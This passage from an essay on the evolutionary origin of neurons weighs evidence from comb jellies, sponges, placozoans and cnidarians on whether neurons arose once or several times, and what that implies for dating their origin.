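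Comb jellies may also have more of the relevant genes than early searches suggested. Researchers recognise related genes by their similar sequences, but comb jelly proteins have changed quickly, and a gene that has changed enough will look like a new one. Burkhardt and Jékely find that comb jellies have a set of synaptic proteins broadly comparable to those of sponges, placozoans and cnidarians, although a few important ones are missing.

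The same difficulty is worse for signalling peptides, because many are only a few amino acids long and a handful of changes can erase any resemblance. Hayakawa, Guzman and colleagues (2022), in *Mass spectrometry of short peptides reveals common features of metazoan peptidergic neurons*, identified such peptides directly in the comb jelly *Bolinopsis mikado* and found them in its neurons and secretory cells. When they exposed larvae to the peptides, one made the mouth open and another made the whole body inflate, so the peptides seem to work as signals.

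Both sides can draw on these results. The sequences are found only in comb jellies, as Moroz's argument would predict, and he cites the study in support. *Neuromuscular organization of the benthic ctenophore, Vallicula multiformis* adds that they are widely conserved within the group, with identical sequences in *Vallicula* and *Bolinopsis* for all but one of the peptides tested. But all living comb jellies may be fairly close relatives, so this similarity doesn't show that the peptides could have stayed recognisable since comb jellies split from other animals.

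The comb jelly peptides resemble those of other animals in how cells finish them, by adding a chemical group called an amide to one end. This similarity is also weak evidence about whether neurons evolved separately, because comb jellies and humans could have inherited peptide signalling from an ancestor that had no neurons. Burkhardt and Jékely note that sponges and some single-celled organisms have the enzyme that adds the amide, and that a green alga uses it to make signalling peptides.

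### What the unusual structures show

The fused nerve net looks like strong evidence for a separate origin because it departs from the basic plan of most nervous systems. Burkhardt and colleagues write that the resemblance between comb jelly nerve nets and those of other animals might be only superficial. Moroz sees the images as further support for his view, but he thinks the fusion is probably a later specialisation. He notes that only five of the 33 cells in the reconstruction were fused and that chemical synapses were common among the others.

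Neurons also fuse in animals with otherwise conventional nervous systems. Squid and their relatives have giant nerve fibres formed from several merged neurons, and biologists have reported fusion in nematodes, leeches and mammals. Like comb jellies, *Hydra* has a nerve net without synapses between its neurons, according to Jokura and Jékely. The neurons in this net, the inner of its two, touch through interlocking projections that may contain gap junctions.

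The comb jelly net could also have evolved separately even if its cells did not. Comb jellies and cnidarians could each have arranged inherited neurons into a net, much as bats and birds each turned inherited forelimbs into wings. Jokura and Jékely describe comb jelly nets as a convergent solution to coordinating a body, which is compatible with Jékely's 2021 argument that at least one kind of comb jelly neuron is homologous to ours.

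The distinctive arrangement of vesicles and mitochondria in comb jelly synapses could also be either an original feature of a separately evolved synapse or a later modification of an inherited one. Comb jelly synapses do share some features with those of cnidarians. For example, in electron microscope images, both usually lack the structures visible on the receiving side of many bilaterian synapses.

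### A possible shared neuron at the mouth

The most specific evidence for shared ancestry comes from one type of cell in *Mnemiopsis*. An earlier team had measured which genes were active in individual cells and sorted the cells into more than 50 groups, but couldn't tell which groups were neurons because no known gene marks neurons in every animal. Researchers later picked out several groups of neurons after identifying the genes for comb jelly neuropeptides. Burkhardt and Jékely then reanalyzed the data to see which groups used genes associated with synapses.

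One group, labelled C35, stood out for the genes its cells use. These include the genes for Unc13 and RIM, two proteins that help release transmitter at bilaterian synapses. RIM holds calcium channels close to the vesicles, so an electrical impulse can trigger release very quickly. The cells also use genes for calcium and potassium channels, at least seven neuropeptides, and a relative of neuroglobin, an oxygen-binding protein typical of bilaterian neurons. Another active gene, Lhx1/5, belongs to a family that helps determine what type of cell develops. Researchers had already located these cells around the mouth and throat by staining for the peptides.

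Burkhardt and Jékely think this cell is homologous to bilaterian neurons. On their account, the common ancestor of comb jellies and humans had a neuron near its mouth that sensed chemicals from food and helped control feeding. After comb jellies split off, descendants of this cell became the dominant type of neuron in the other lineage and spread through the body, perhaps as animals began to hunt one another and needed faster reactions.

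The combination of genes is striking, but any fast-signalling cell might have some of them. Unc13, RIM and calcium channels work together, so natural selection for rapid release could have favoured all three. Lhx1/5 and the neuroglobin relative are more informative because rapid release does not obviously require them. The search also covered more than 50 groups of cells, and the closest match among so many would probably resemble a bilaterian neuron to some degree by chance. Burkhardt and Jékely inferred how the cell works from its active genes, and confirming this would require electrical recordings.

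### Whether evolution could have recruited the same genes twice

Moroz and Romanova reject arguments that rely on a few shared genes. They call structures "homocratic" if the same genes control their development, whether or not the structures share an origin. The gene Pax6, for example, is associated with light detection, and Distal-less with the tips of growing structures. Both are active in some body parts that are not homologous. A small change in the DNA that controls a set of genes can switch the whole set on in a new type of cell. Two lineages could therefore have independently evolved similar neurons that use the same genes.

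Evidence that neurons in different species share an ancestry can come from their position, their distinctive properties and intermediate forms in related species. The neurobiologist Dmitry Sakharov used these criteria in the 1970s to match individual neurons across molluscs. Biologists can use them to trace one pair of serotonin neurons that helps to start feeding to an ancestor that lived more than 380 million years ago. The criteria are much harder to apply to comb jellies and humans because no living animals form a series of intermediates between them.

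This is a good reason not to treat the mouth neuron as proof of shared ancestry. But if the genes active in a neuron are a poor guide to its origin, so are the genes missing from it, and much of Moroz's case depends on missing genes. Moroz and Romanova also say that existing data do not support a single origin. That seems too strong, since the mouth neuron is some evidence for one, even if similar neurons could have evolved twice.

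Neurons could more easily have evolved twice if synapses are easy to make. Burkhardt and Jékely describe an experiment in which researchers made ordinary vertebrate cells produce just two synaptic proteins, and the cells began to form structures like those on the sending side of a synapse. They take this to mean that synapses could easily have evolved several times. These structures are far from a working neuron, but the result makes a second origin more plausible. Burkhardt and Jékely also allow that comb jellies may have evolved some types of synapse independently.

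### Inherited parts

The two sides agree about much of what came before neurons. Moroz thinks neurons evolved from secretory cells, which release substances into their surroundings. Burkhardt and Jékely describe early animals in which many kinds of cell signalled without synapses, by releasing peptides and other substances. Many of the parts that neurons use are older than animals. Single-celled relatives of animals have Unc13 and several other proteins that neurons use to release transmitter, and even green algae can produce electrical impulses.

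An intermediate position is that comb jellies and humans inherited the parts of a neuron, and each lineage put them together after the split. We would then expect shared genes even if neurons arose twice. The remaining question is how much of the assembly had already happened in the common ancestor.

Bobkov and colleagues argue that the nerve and muscle cells of comb jellies, cnidarians and bilaterians all descend from an electrically excitable cell in the last common ancestor of living animals. The team includes Ryan, who led the 2013 genome study. They studied muscle cells from *Mnemiopsis*, which are easier to isolate and identify than its neurons. They measured the currents that flowed when they changed a cell's voltage and found sodium, calcium and potassium currents broadly like those in other animals. They also found that some muscle cells can fire impulses without contracting, so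 these cells may help carry signals as well as moving the body.

Their experiments show that comb jelly muscle works much like other excitable tissue, but provide less support for a single ancestral cell type. The team did not record from neurons, and it sequenced the active genes of only four muscle cells. Because electrical impulses are older than animals, different lineages could have built excitable cells from the same inherited channels. An ancestral cell that fired impulses would not necessarily have been a neuron, which also needs a way to pass signals quickly to particular other cells.

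Another possibility is that comb jellies inherited some of their neurons and evolved others. Burkhardt and colleagues call the comb jelly nervous system a mosaic of parts with different histories and say it will be hard to tell the new parts from old ones that have changed beyond recognition. A single inherited type would show that neurons existed before comb jellies split from the human line. The mouth neuron would be such a type if it is homologous to ours, even if the fused net and most other comb jelly neurons came later. A separate origin requires that comb jellies inherited none of their neurons, and evidence about the nerve net alone cannot establish that.

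## Sponges and whether they lost neurons

If neurons arose only once and comb jellies branched off first, sponges must have lost theirs. The alternative is primary absence, meaning no ancestor of sponges ever had a neuron. Biologists have looked for signs of either history in the behavior, genes and cell functions of living sponges.

### How sponges act without neurons

A sponge feeds by pumping water through canals in its body. Cells called choanocytes line small chambers along the canals. Each choanocyte has a beating flagellum (a long cilium) inside a collar of fine projections. A mesh between the projections, with gaps of 40 to 70 nanometres, catches bacteria. A filter this fine clogs easily, and according to Leys (2015), in *Elements of a nervous system in sponges*, keeping unwanted particles out of it is the main thing sponges do apart from feeding.

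The freshwater sponge *Ephydatia muelleri* protects its filter with a slow "sneeze". When researchers shake the sponge or add ink to its water, its canals swell and then contract, and over several hours it pushes the ink out in clumps. The sponge seems to sense the disturbance with short, motionless cilia inside its osculum, the chimney through which water leaves. If researchers remove the osculum, or only its cilia, the usual triggers no longer make the sponge sneeze.

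Chemical signals then spread the response. The transmitter glutamate sets off a full sneeze, which can be prevented by drugs that block glutamate receptors or by ten minutes in a solution of GABA. Leys thinks that one cell releases glutamate, which causes calcium to enter neighbouring cells, and these release glutamate in turn. The details differ between sponges. In *Tethya wilhelma*, for example, GABA triggers contractions.

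This relay is very slow. Contractions in *Tethya* spread at about 12.5 micrometres a second, or a centimetre in 13 minutes. They probably don't involve electrical impulses. In 1967 Prosser found that sponges could still contract in water with ten times the usual potassium concentration, which would normally disrupt the voltage that impulses depend on.

Glass sponges, which mostly live in deep, cold water, use electrical impulses. In the 1970s a researcher placed flow meters in the oscula of glass sponges 25 metres down, and the sponges stopped pumping when approaching divers stirred up sediment. Laboratory experiments showed that the signal to stop pumping could take a roundabout route through a sponge but could not jump between separate pieces, which suggested that it was electrical. Leys and Mackie recorded the impulse in 1997. It lasts 5 seconds and travels at 0.27 centimetres a second,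 about 200 times as fast as a contraction in *Tethya*.

A glass sponge can carry this impulse because its tissue is a syncytium, like the nerve net of a young comb jelly, with no membranes between cells to block the current. The impulse depends on calcium and potassium, and cutting the sodium in the water to a quarter of its normal level hardly affects it. Leys doubts that this system replaced lost nerves. The syncytium forms when cells of the embryo fuse, in a way that biologists have not seen in other sponges or any other animals, and it may have evolved to shut off the pumps quickly before sediment could damage the filter. That is plausible, but it tells us little about earlier ancestors, because sponges could have lost neurons long before one group of them evolved a new way to send impulses.

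### Synapse parts without synapses

A dense scaffold of proteins holds the transmitter receptors in place on the receiving side of many synapses. The sponge *Amphimedon queenslandica* has genes for nearly all the main scaffold proteins, and other sponges have many of these genes too. But electron microscopists have found no clear synapse in any sponge.

Many scaffold proteins are older than animals, as are several of the proteins that neurons use to release transmitter. Alié and Manuel (2010), in *The backbone of the post-synaptic density originated in a unicellular ancestor*, traced the core of the scaffold to an ancestor that animals share with choanoflagellates. Both sponges and the choanoflagellate *Monosiga* have a gene for Shank, the main protein that organises the scaffold in mammals.

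Choanoflagellates are single-celled and have no neurons, so these proteins must first have done other jobs. Sponges would have inherited the genes whether or not any of their ancestors had neurons. Having the genes also doesn't show that sponges still use them together. One analysis of *Amphimedon* found that small groups of the scaffold genes were active together, but the full set was not. In *Amphimedon* larvae, several of the genes are active in cells that may help the larva sense where to settle. This is puzzling because in a nervous system the scaffold is in the cell that receives a signal from a sensory cell.

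### The neuroid cells

In *Profiling cellular diversity in sponges informs animal cell type and nervous system evolution*, Musser, Schippers and colleagues (2021) sequenced RNA from individual cells of the freshwater sponge *Spongilla lacustris* to find out which cells in an adult sponge use synapse genes. They grouped the cells by their active genes and found 18 types, including contractile cells that respond to nitric oxide, amoeba-like cells that engulf particles, and choanocytes.

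Genes that neurons use to send signals were active in a type of mobile secretory cell, which the team called neuroid, and genes that neurons use to receive signals were active in the choanocytes. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Whole-body single-cell RNA sequencing reveals neural elements in a sponge*, had described the set of receiving genes as nearly complete. X-ray and electron microscope images showed that the neuroid cells contain vesicles and wrap long extensions around the collars and cilia of choanocytes.

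The two cell types are therefore in the right place to communicate, and neuroid cells have active genes for sending signals while choanocytes have active genes for receiving them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sponge Genes Hint at the Origins of Neurons and Other Cells*, the team suggested that neuroid cells monitor the microbes in the feeding chambers and adjust how the choanocytes feed. Science News' *Brainless sponges contain early echoes of a nervous system* reported that some of the cilia near neuroid cells were bent as if they had stopped beating. But a still image cannot show whether a signal from the neuroid cell stopped them. Testing that would require activating or removing neuroid cells in a living sponge and watching the cilia.

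Musser's team describes the sponge as an animal without a nervous system and does not claim to have found neurons. They conclude that it has a communication system built from groups of genes that other animals incorporated into their synapses. Their 2019 preprint also proposed that an early "neuro-immune system" had cleared intruders and controlled the beating of cilia, but the abstract of the published paper omits this proposal.

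The paper's conclusion implies that the groups of genes existed before synapses did, which fits the view that sponges' ancestors never had neurons. But the genes' activity in a living sponge cannot establish that order by itself, because neuroid cells could also descend from neurons that lost their synapses. Pawel Burkhardt and Leonid Moroz, who disagree about the origin of comb jelly neurons, both co-wrote the paper. Detlev Arendt, whose laboratory led the work, later said in Scientific American's *Did Neurons Evolve Twice?* that he was undecided whether sponges had lost neurons or comb jellies had evolved them separately.

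### Looking for traces of lost neurons

If sponges lost neurons, they might still carry genes that first evolved for use in neurons. Possible examples are the genes for receptors that open an ion channel as soon as glutamate binds. Researchers found similar genes in three of eight sponge species, yet the known responses of these sponges seem too slow to need such receptors. Leys speculates that the receptors could serve a fast response to injury, perhaps the release of defensive chemicals. A gene with no use would probably have decayed over hundreds of millions of years, so the receptors presumably do something for the sponge, and they could have first evolved for that use rather than for neurons.

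Sponges should lack genes useful only in neurons if their ancestors never had neurons, or if they lost them long enough ago for those genes to disappear. Jékely and colleagues note that sponges lack innexins, the proteins that form gap junctions in cnidarians and most invertebrates, and opsins, the light-sensitive proteins of animal eyes. Both absences are compatible with either history. Searches can also miss genes. By 2015, researchers had found no voltage-sensitive ion channel in sponges, even though glass sponges fire impulses and almost certainly need one. They had not found neuropeptides in sponges either, but have since identified similar molecules in some sponges and in choanoflagellates.

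Which cells use these genes is a little more informative. A cell descended from neurons might still use many neuronal genes together, whereas a sponge whose ancestors never had neurons should use them in cells with other jobs. In *Spongilla*, the sending and receiving genes are mostly active in different kinds of cells, both involved in feeding or its control. *Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution* also found that sponges lack a pattern of gene activity that placozoan peptide-secreting cells share with the neurons of cnidarians and bilaterians. These results favour primary absence only slightly, because comb jellies have neurons but also lack this pattern.

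Traces of a lost nervous system might also appear during a sponge's development, since embryos and larvae sometimes keep features that adults have lost. Sponges have the core genes of the Notch pathway, which helps determine which cells become neurons in other animals. *Evolution and Function of the Notch Signaling Pathway* takes this as a sign that the pathway is older than nervous systems. That may be right, but sponges could also have lost their neurons and kept the pathway for other purposes.

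The flask cells of *Amphimedon* larvae are a better candidate. They have a cilium, vesicles and extensions resembling those of a neuron, and they look much like the sensory cells that release signalling chemicals in the larvae of cnidarians and bilaterians. The two kinds of cell could share an ancestor, which might have been a neuron or an earlier secretory cell. According to *Alternative neural systems*, it is equally feasible that evolution put similar parts together twice. When the larva becomes an adult, its flask cells can turn into stem-like cells and then into choanocytes and other types, so they do not build even a temporary nervous system.

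*Vendozoa and selective forces on animal origin and early diversification* suggests that flask cells came before neurons. On this account, the larva of an early sponge-like animal used flask cells to settle on a surface. Some of these cells evolved into stinging cells, and nervous systems arose because they helped the animal coordinate sensing a good site with attaching to it. This explains how neurons could have evolved from a sponge-like ancestor, but doesn't show that they did. Comb jellies would need a separate explanation if they branched off earlier.

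The evidence from sponges slightly favours the view that their ancestors never had neurons. Nothing yet found in a living sponge requires an ancestor with neurons. But sponges could look much the same today if they had lost their neurons early and completely, so this evidence can't outweigh a strong case from comb jellies that neurons evolved only once.

### Why a sponge might lose neurons

Max Telford, a zoologist at University College London, told Scientific American that sponges could plausibly have lost their nervous system because sedentary filter feeders do not need a complex one. Neurons use a lot of energy, and an animal that never chases or flees might do better without them. Biologists who think sponges lost their neurons also think their field has been too reluctant to consider the idea, because people tend to expect evolution to make animals more complex.

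But a sedentary life does not usually lead to the loss of neurons. Mussels, barnacles and adult sea squirts also stay in one place and filter their food, yet they have kept their neurons. Sponge larvae swim, and some steer by light and change direction within seconds. In *Amphimedon*, each light-sensitive cell probably responds on its own as the larva rotates. If sponges lost neurons, their larvae must have lost them too, so becoming sedentary as adults cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the larvae were small and simple enough to manage without them.

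The best-established loss of a nervous system is in the myxozoans, microscopic parasites closely related to jellyfish and sea anemones. Telford cites them as a precedent for neuron loss in sponges. The ancestors of myxozoans almost certainly had neurons, since their close relatives have them. But if sponges branched off first or second on the animal family tree, we cannot tell from their relatives alone whether their ancestors had neurons.

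Myxozoans also live inside other animals, which provide food and shelter. In *Independent origins of neurons and synapses*, Moroz and his co-author object that biologists know of no non-parasitic lineage that has lost its nervous system. This is good evidence that such losses are rare, because many free-living lineages could have lost theirs. But it can't rule out a loss in sponges, because sponges and placozoans are the only free-living animals without neurons, and biologists dispute whether they lost them.

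The precedents are also a poor guide to how easily the first nervous systems could have disappeared. Free-living animals today mostly depend on neurons to find food, escape predators and move. An early animal with a few neurons around its mouth might have depended on them much less. Jékely and colleagues think that if comb jellies branched off first, any nervous system in the common ancestor was probably very simple. Leys argues that sponges are unlikely to have lost nerves, partly because the sense organs of comb jellies are much more sophisticated than anything in a sponge, but comb jellies could have evolved those organs after the two lineages separated.

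*Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems* argues that anyone who proposes that sponges lost a nervous system has to consider the conditions in which their ancestor would have needed one. Leys finds those conditions hard to imagine. The first animals probably had only bacteria and other microbes to eat, and filtering would have been an efficient way to collect them. A predator like a modern comb jelly would have had nothing to hunt. This is a reasonable argument against an ancestor resembling a comb jelly, but a small animal grazing on microbes could still have used neurons to sense food and control its mouth.

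### What a loss would mean for the date

If sponges and comb jellies both inherited neurons and sponges later lost them, the first neurons are older than the last common ancestor of living animals. The evolution anchor would then have to start by the first split among living animals, however late the oldest fossil with signs of a nervous system is. Scientific American dates that ancestor to nearly a billion years ago, but the figure depends on molecular clocks.

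If sponges never had neurons, neurons could have evolved later in the human line, at any point between the branching of sponges and the split between cnidarians and bilaterians. Living sponges cannot narrow this interval, but placozoans and cnidarians are on the human side of the split from sponges, and their cells may show how far the assembly of neurons had progressed.

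## Placozoans, cnidarians and the neurons that humans inherited

If cnidarian neurons and ours have a common origin, as most biologists think, then neurons arose in the human line no later than its split from the cnidarians, regardless of what happened in comb jellies and sponges. The position of cnidarians on the evolutionary tree is fairly secure, since only placozoans might be as closely related to bilaterians.

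### What cnidarian and bilaterian neurons share

Much of the evidence comes from *Nematostella vectensis*, a small sea anemone whose genes researchers can alter. *Evolution of eumetazoan nervous systems* (Kelava, Rentzsch and Technau, 2015) describes two connected nerve nets, one in the anemone's outer tissue layer and one in its inner layer. The nets contain sensory cells and ganglion cells, which resemble the neurons that link other neurons in bilaterians.

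*Nematostella* makes neurons in much the same way as bilaterians. Its neurons develop from progenitor cells within a sheet of tissue, according to *Regulation of Nematostella neural progenitors by SoxB, Notch and bHLH genes* (2015). *A cellular and molecular analysis of SoxB-driven neurogenesis in a cnidarian* (2022) notes that SoxB genes help drive this process in cnidarians, vertebrates, insects, nematodes and flatworms. The Wnt signalling pathway also seems to promote neurons in both cnidarians and bilaterians. Blocking it in *Nematostella* embryos sharply reduced the numbers of several kinds of neuron, and activating it increased them.

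*Hydra* is different because its neurons come from stem cells that can also produce other kinds of cell. But biologists have found these stem cells only in *Hydra* and its close relatives, so the cells probably evolved within the cnidarians.

*Nematostella* neurons also develop differently from bilaterian neurons in some ways. The animal's inner tissue layer can produce neurons without help from the outer layer, whereas bilaterian neurons come from the outer layer. A signal called BMP suppresses neurons in flies and vertebrates but promotes them in later *Nematostella* embryos. These differences are weak evidence against common ancestry, because development can change a great deal without a new origin of neurons. Some cnidarian neurons could still be new.

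The synapses also have parts in common. Burkhardt and Jékely describe cnidarian synapses as sparse, often with vesicles on both sides, so a signal can cross in either direction. On the receiving side, *Nematostella* muscle cells use the genes for the scaffold proteins Homer and Shank along with those for glutamate receptors, and Homer gathers in small spots at the muscles. In comb jellies, by contrast, the scaffold genes are active so broadly that their activity doesn't identify particular receiving cells.

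*The chemical brain hypothesis for the origin of nervous systems* (Jékely, 2021) traces at least six families of signalling peptides to the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians. In *Hydra*, peptides from one of these families, the RFamides, open ion channels in muscle cells directly, so they may act as fast transmitters. But placozoans, which have no neurons, also use signalling peptides. The shared peptides therefore show that the ancestor had peptide-releasing cells, though those cells might not have been neurons.

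### The peptide-secreting cells of placozoans

A placozoan consists of two layers of cells with contractile fibre cells between them. It glides on its cilia over algae and other microbes and digests them outside its body. Hundreds of its cells can change their behaviour together while it feeds, although it has neither synapses nor gap junctions. Peptides seem to provide much of the coordination. Depending on which peptide researchers add to the water, the animal crinkles, rotates, flattens or lets go of the surface.

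In *Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution* (2023), Sebastián Najle and colleagues looked for similarities between neurons and the cells that release these peptides. They compared four placozoan species from three genera, sequencing RNA from about 65,000 single cells and mapping the stretches of DNA that control the cells' genes. They found these stretches by locating where the chromatin (DNA and its packaging proteins) was open or carried chemical marks typical of active regions. Each species had between 19,000 and 25,000 of them, and short sequences within them indicated which regulatory proteins could bind there.

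The team found 14 types of peptide-secreting cell. They made up 11–17% of the cells sampled but two-thirds of the body's cell types. Each type had its own combination of regulatory genes and receptors, much as different neurons do. The cells used about 25 specific receptor genes from one large family, compared with two in other cells. Chemical analysis of two of the species identified 60 small peptides.

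The peptide cells also expressed most of the genes that cnidarian and bilaterian neurons use to release transmitter, including those for Unc13, RIM and the calcium channels that trigger release. But the team found no placozoan cell type that expressed the genes for the receiving side of a synapse together. The peptide cells expressed very few ion channel genes, and they lack the long extensions of a typical neuron.

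These cells seem to develop like neurons. Their progenitors, at the rim of the animal, use SoxB genes and several others that are active in developing neurons in mice, *Nematostella* and *Hydra*. In many animals, the Notch pathway stops neighbouring cells from becoming neurons. When the team blocked it in *Trichoplax* with two different drugs, the proportion of progenitors rose, and one of the drugs had the same effect in another placozoan. Both drugs make *Nematostella* produce more neurons. This is stronger evidence than shared genes alone, because it shows that the pathway limits the production of both kinds of cell.

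Najle and colleagues listed the genes that were especially active in each animal's neurons or, if it had none, in its most neuron-like cells. They traced these lists back along the evolutionary tree to see when the genes came together.

| Common ancestor | Genes traced to that stage | Main functions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ancestors shared with sponges or comb jellies | 46 | No particular link to neurons |
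| Placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians | 162 | Releasing transmitter and other signals |
| Cnidarians and bilaterians | 55 | Receiving signals at synapses, growing long extensions, ion channels |
| Bilaterians | 48 | More specialised synapses and ion channels, including those for GABA |

The comb jelly result is consistent with their neurons having evolved separately, but the method could have missed a rare neuron type that they share with other animals. A gene counted as neuronal only if it was at least twice as active as usual in a quarter or more of an animal's neuron groups. The possible shared neuron at the comb jelly's mouth is only one type among several, so its distinctive genes could fall below this threshold. Najle's team says that how comb jelly neurons fit into its account is a major open question.

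### From released peptides to chosen targets

According to the team, the common ancestor of placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians had cells that coordinated their neighbours by releasing peptides. After placozoans branched off, this cell lineage gained long extensions, fast electrical signals and the receiving side of the synapse in the ancestors of cnidarians and bilaterians. The cells could then send signals to specific targets further away.

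The idea that neurons came from secretory cells is much older than this evidence. *Multiple Origins of Neurons From Secretory Cells* (2021) traces it to the 1950s. Jékely's "chemical brain hypothesis" explains why each step might have been useful.

In a small animal, cells can form a network without touching one another. One cell releases a peptide, and only cells with the matching receptor respond. New peptide signals can evolve fairly easily, since a peptide of five amino acids has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. A mutation in a gene can produce a new peptide, whereas a new small transmitter such as dopamine usually requires a new enzyme.

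But diffusion is slow over long distances. A peptide the size of oxytocin, with nine amino acids, has a diffusion coefficient of about 430 square micrometres a second. The typical time to cover a distance is the distance squared divided by twice this figure, so the peptide takes about a second to travel 30 micrometres, 20 minutes to travel a millimetre and more than a day to travel a centimetre. It also becomes more dilute as it spreads. Jékely estimates that a peptide cell can signal over only a few tens of micrometres.

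An animal can overcome this limit by spreading many peptide cells over its body, as placozoans do. Jékely suggests that long extensions first evolved because they gave each cell more surface from which to release peptides. In this account, synapses then linked cells of the same type so that they released their peptides together, and only later began to control muscles and cilia directly.

The jellyfish *Clytia* may preserve something like a middle stage of this sequence. Light-sensitive cells with branched extensions cover its gonad, and at dawn they release a peptide that makes the eggs mature. Jékely predicts that synapses connect these cells to one another, which electron microscopy could test. The placozoan results support his claim that secretion came first, but they provide little evidence about whether extensions or synapses came next, because placozoan peptide cells have neither.

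### Whether cnidarians evolved their own neurons

Moroz and Romanova suggest that neurons arose three times, and write that biologists have not recognised any homologous neurons in cnidarians and bilaterians. If the two groups did evolve neurons separately, the neurons that humans inherited evolved after the groups split, and the latest possible date for their origin would move forward to the last common ancestor of living bilaterians.

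The placozoan evidence makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that cnidarians and bilaterians evolved neurons separately. If an ancestor without neurons already had the progenitor genes, the peptides and the machinery for releasing them, both groups would share all of these even if each had evolved its own neurons. The 55 genes for receiving signals, growing extensions and carrying currents are better evidence that the groups inherited neurons from a common ancestor. But Najle's team traced these genes with a method that assumes each gene joined the neuronal programme only once, although it could drop out many times. The method therefore cannot test whether the two groups recruited the genes separately.

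At least one part of fast signalling probably evolved more than once. Burkhardt and Jékely conclude that sodium-based impulses arose independently in placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians, because each group's channels select sodium differently. They think the first neurons used calcium instead.

A common origin still seems much more likely. Otherwise, cnidarians and bilaterians would each have had to turn the same kind of secretory cell into a neuron, using many of the same genes for synapses and extensions. Starting from the same cell would have made this easier, but a single origin before the split explains the shared genes more simply. A single origin doesn't require every cnidarian neuron to have a bilaterian counterpart.

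### Whether placozoans lost neurons

In the stepwise account, placozoans are a guide to what came before neurons. They could instead descend from animals that had neurons and lost them, in which case their peptide cells might be remnants of a nervous system.

The position of placozoans on the animal tree matters a great deal. Najle's team analysed 81 species using 16 datasets, and in all the analyses with the best-fitting models, placozoans branched off before cnidarians and bilaterians split. The team also found no support in placozoan chromosomes for a closer link to cnidarians, although Schultz's team had interpreted the chromosome evidence as supporting one.

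Laumer, Gruber-Vodicka and colleagues had also concluded in *Support for a clade of Placozoa and Cnidaria* (2018) that placozoans and cnidarians are sister groups. They tested 1,388 genes for bias caused by species differing in their mix of amino acids, and about 55% failed. Datasets of genes that passed grouped placozoans with cnidarians, while datasets of genes that failed grouped cnidarians with bilaterians. Najle's team also tried to reduce this bias but got the opposite answer. The result again depended on the dataset in *A taxon-rich and genome-scale phylogeny of Opisthokonta* (2024).

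Burkhardt and Jékely accept Laumer's tree, which implies that placozoans must have lost neurons if cnidarian neurons are homologous to ours. They think placozoans lost their synapses and returned to signalling with peptides. Jékely's hypothesis does not require that placozoans' ancestors never had neurons, since an animal that lost its synapses could still show how peptides alone coordinate a body.

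Placozoans have lost some relevant genes. *Trichoplax* has no gene for Shank, though sponges and the choanoflagellate *Monosiga* have one. *The backbone of the post-synaptic density originated in a unicellular ancestor* infers that placozoans lost it, wherever they belong on the animal tree. This does not show that they lost synapses, because sponges have Shank but no synapses. But it means that a gene's absence from placozoans is not reliable evidence that their ancestors lacked it.

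Animals rarely lose their neurons, which is an argument against the idea that placozoans lost theirs, as it is for sponges. Besides the myxozoans, Jékely and colleagues know of only one complete loss, in the adults of some parasitic relatives of barnacles. Unlike these parasites, placozoans still move about and look for food. But they are thin enough for diffusion to serve many of their needs, which might have made neurons less valuable to them.

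Establishing where placozoans belong on the animal tree would help most in determining whether they lost neurons or never had them, but only a sister-group relationship with cnidarians would come close to settling the question. If placozoans branched off earlier, they could still have lost neurons that evolved before then. Confirming that the comb jelly's mouth neuron is homologous to ours would point to such a loss, because the ancestors of placozoans would then have had neurons whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first.

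Placozoans might also have a life stage that nobody has seen. In the laboratory they reproduce by dividing, and the few embryos described so far stopped developing early. A larva with neurons would be strong evidence for simplification, but a larva without them would be less informative, since it could have lost its neurons too. Cells that still used receiving-side or extension genes together would also hint at a lost nervous system, but Najle's team found no such pattern for the receiving side. For now, the stepwise account fits that team's tree well, but it is untenable for placozoans if Laumer's tree is right.

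### Where to draw the line

Placozoan peptide cells do part of what neurons do. They release signals that reach cells with particular receptors and change the behaviour of the whole animal. Some peptide cells have a cilium and may sense their surroundings. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, puts neurons and peptide-secreting cells in the same evolutionary stage, in which certain cells specialise in coordinating the rest.

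If such cells count as neurons, the latest possible start date moves back by one split on Najle's tree, to before placozoans branched off. It would move back further if the peptide cells of comb jellies have the same origin. On Laumer's tree the date would not change, because the last common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians was also an ancestor of placozoans.

Defining neurons simply as cells that release peptides would be too broad, since even a green alga signals with peptides. Requiring cells that specialise in coordinating a body would exclude the alga and keep the placozoan cells. But a definition based on what cells do rather than how they are built makes the date hard to determine, because biologists would have to infer what cells did in an ancestor that left no record of its behaviour.

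Impulses are easier to measure, but they are a poor way to tell neurons from other cells, because glass sponges and several single-celled organisms also produce them. Burkhardt and Jékely also cite recordings of fast impulses in placozoans. If every cell that fires impulses counted as a neuron, the first neurons would have evolved well before the first animals.

Long extensions are visible under a microscope and let a cell reach distant targets. A definition of neurons based on them would exclude the placozoan peptide cells but include placozoan fibre cells, whose main function is to contract, and the neuroid cells of sponges.

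In *Alternative neural systems*, Moroz and Romanova prefer to define neurons as secretory cells with synapses that integrate signals and pass them on in a particular direction. This definition excludes sponges and placozoans and includes comb jellies, cnidarians and bilaterians, whether or not their neurons have a common origin. It also fits the distinction between broadcasting a signal to nearby cells and sending it to a specific one.

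The rule has exceptions. The bag cells of the sea slug *Aplysia* release hormones and have no ordinary synapses, yet they belong to its nervous system. Moroz and Romanova point out that every known nervous system nevertheless has chemical synapses somewhere. Synapses are therefore a better test of whether an animal has a nervous system than of whether a particular cell is a neuron.

Any sharp line between neurons and other cells will be somewhat arbitrary if neurons evolved in steps. Moroz and Romanova quote a discussion from some 60 years ago in which George Mackie asked Adrian Horridge how to separate nerve cells from other cells that conduct signals. Horridge replied by asking how many stones one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap.

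For the evolution anchor, synapses are probably the most useful criterion. Cotra noted the number of synapses in a nematode when she estimated its computation, and synapses signal over milliseconds, while peptides take seconds. Starting with synapses leaves out the time it took the release machinery and the progenitor programme to evolve, which a broader count of evolution's search might include. But it avoids giving a placozoan the same processing rate as a worm with hundreds of connected neurons. If Najle's tree is right and comb jelly neurons evolved separately, the count for the human line would start after placozoans branched off and before cnidarians and bilaterians split.

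## Ediacaran fossils and the latest possible date

The oldest fossilised nerves come from the Cambrian, which began about 539 Ma. Neurons must be older than that, because rocks from the preceding Ediacaran period contain the bodies and trails of animals that seem to belong to groups with neurons. These fossils set the latest possible date for the origin of neurons, but they cannot show the actual date.

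### From a fossil to a neuron

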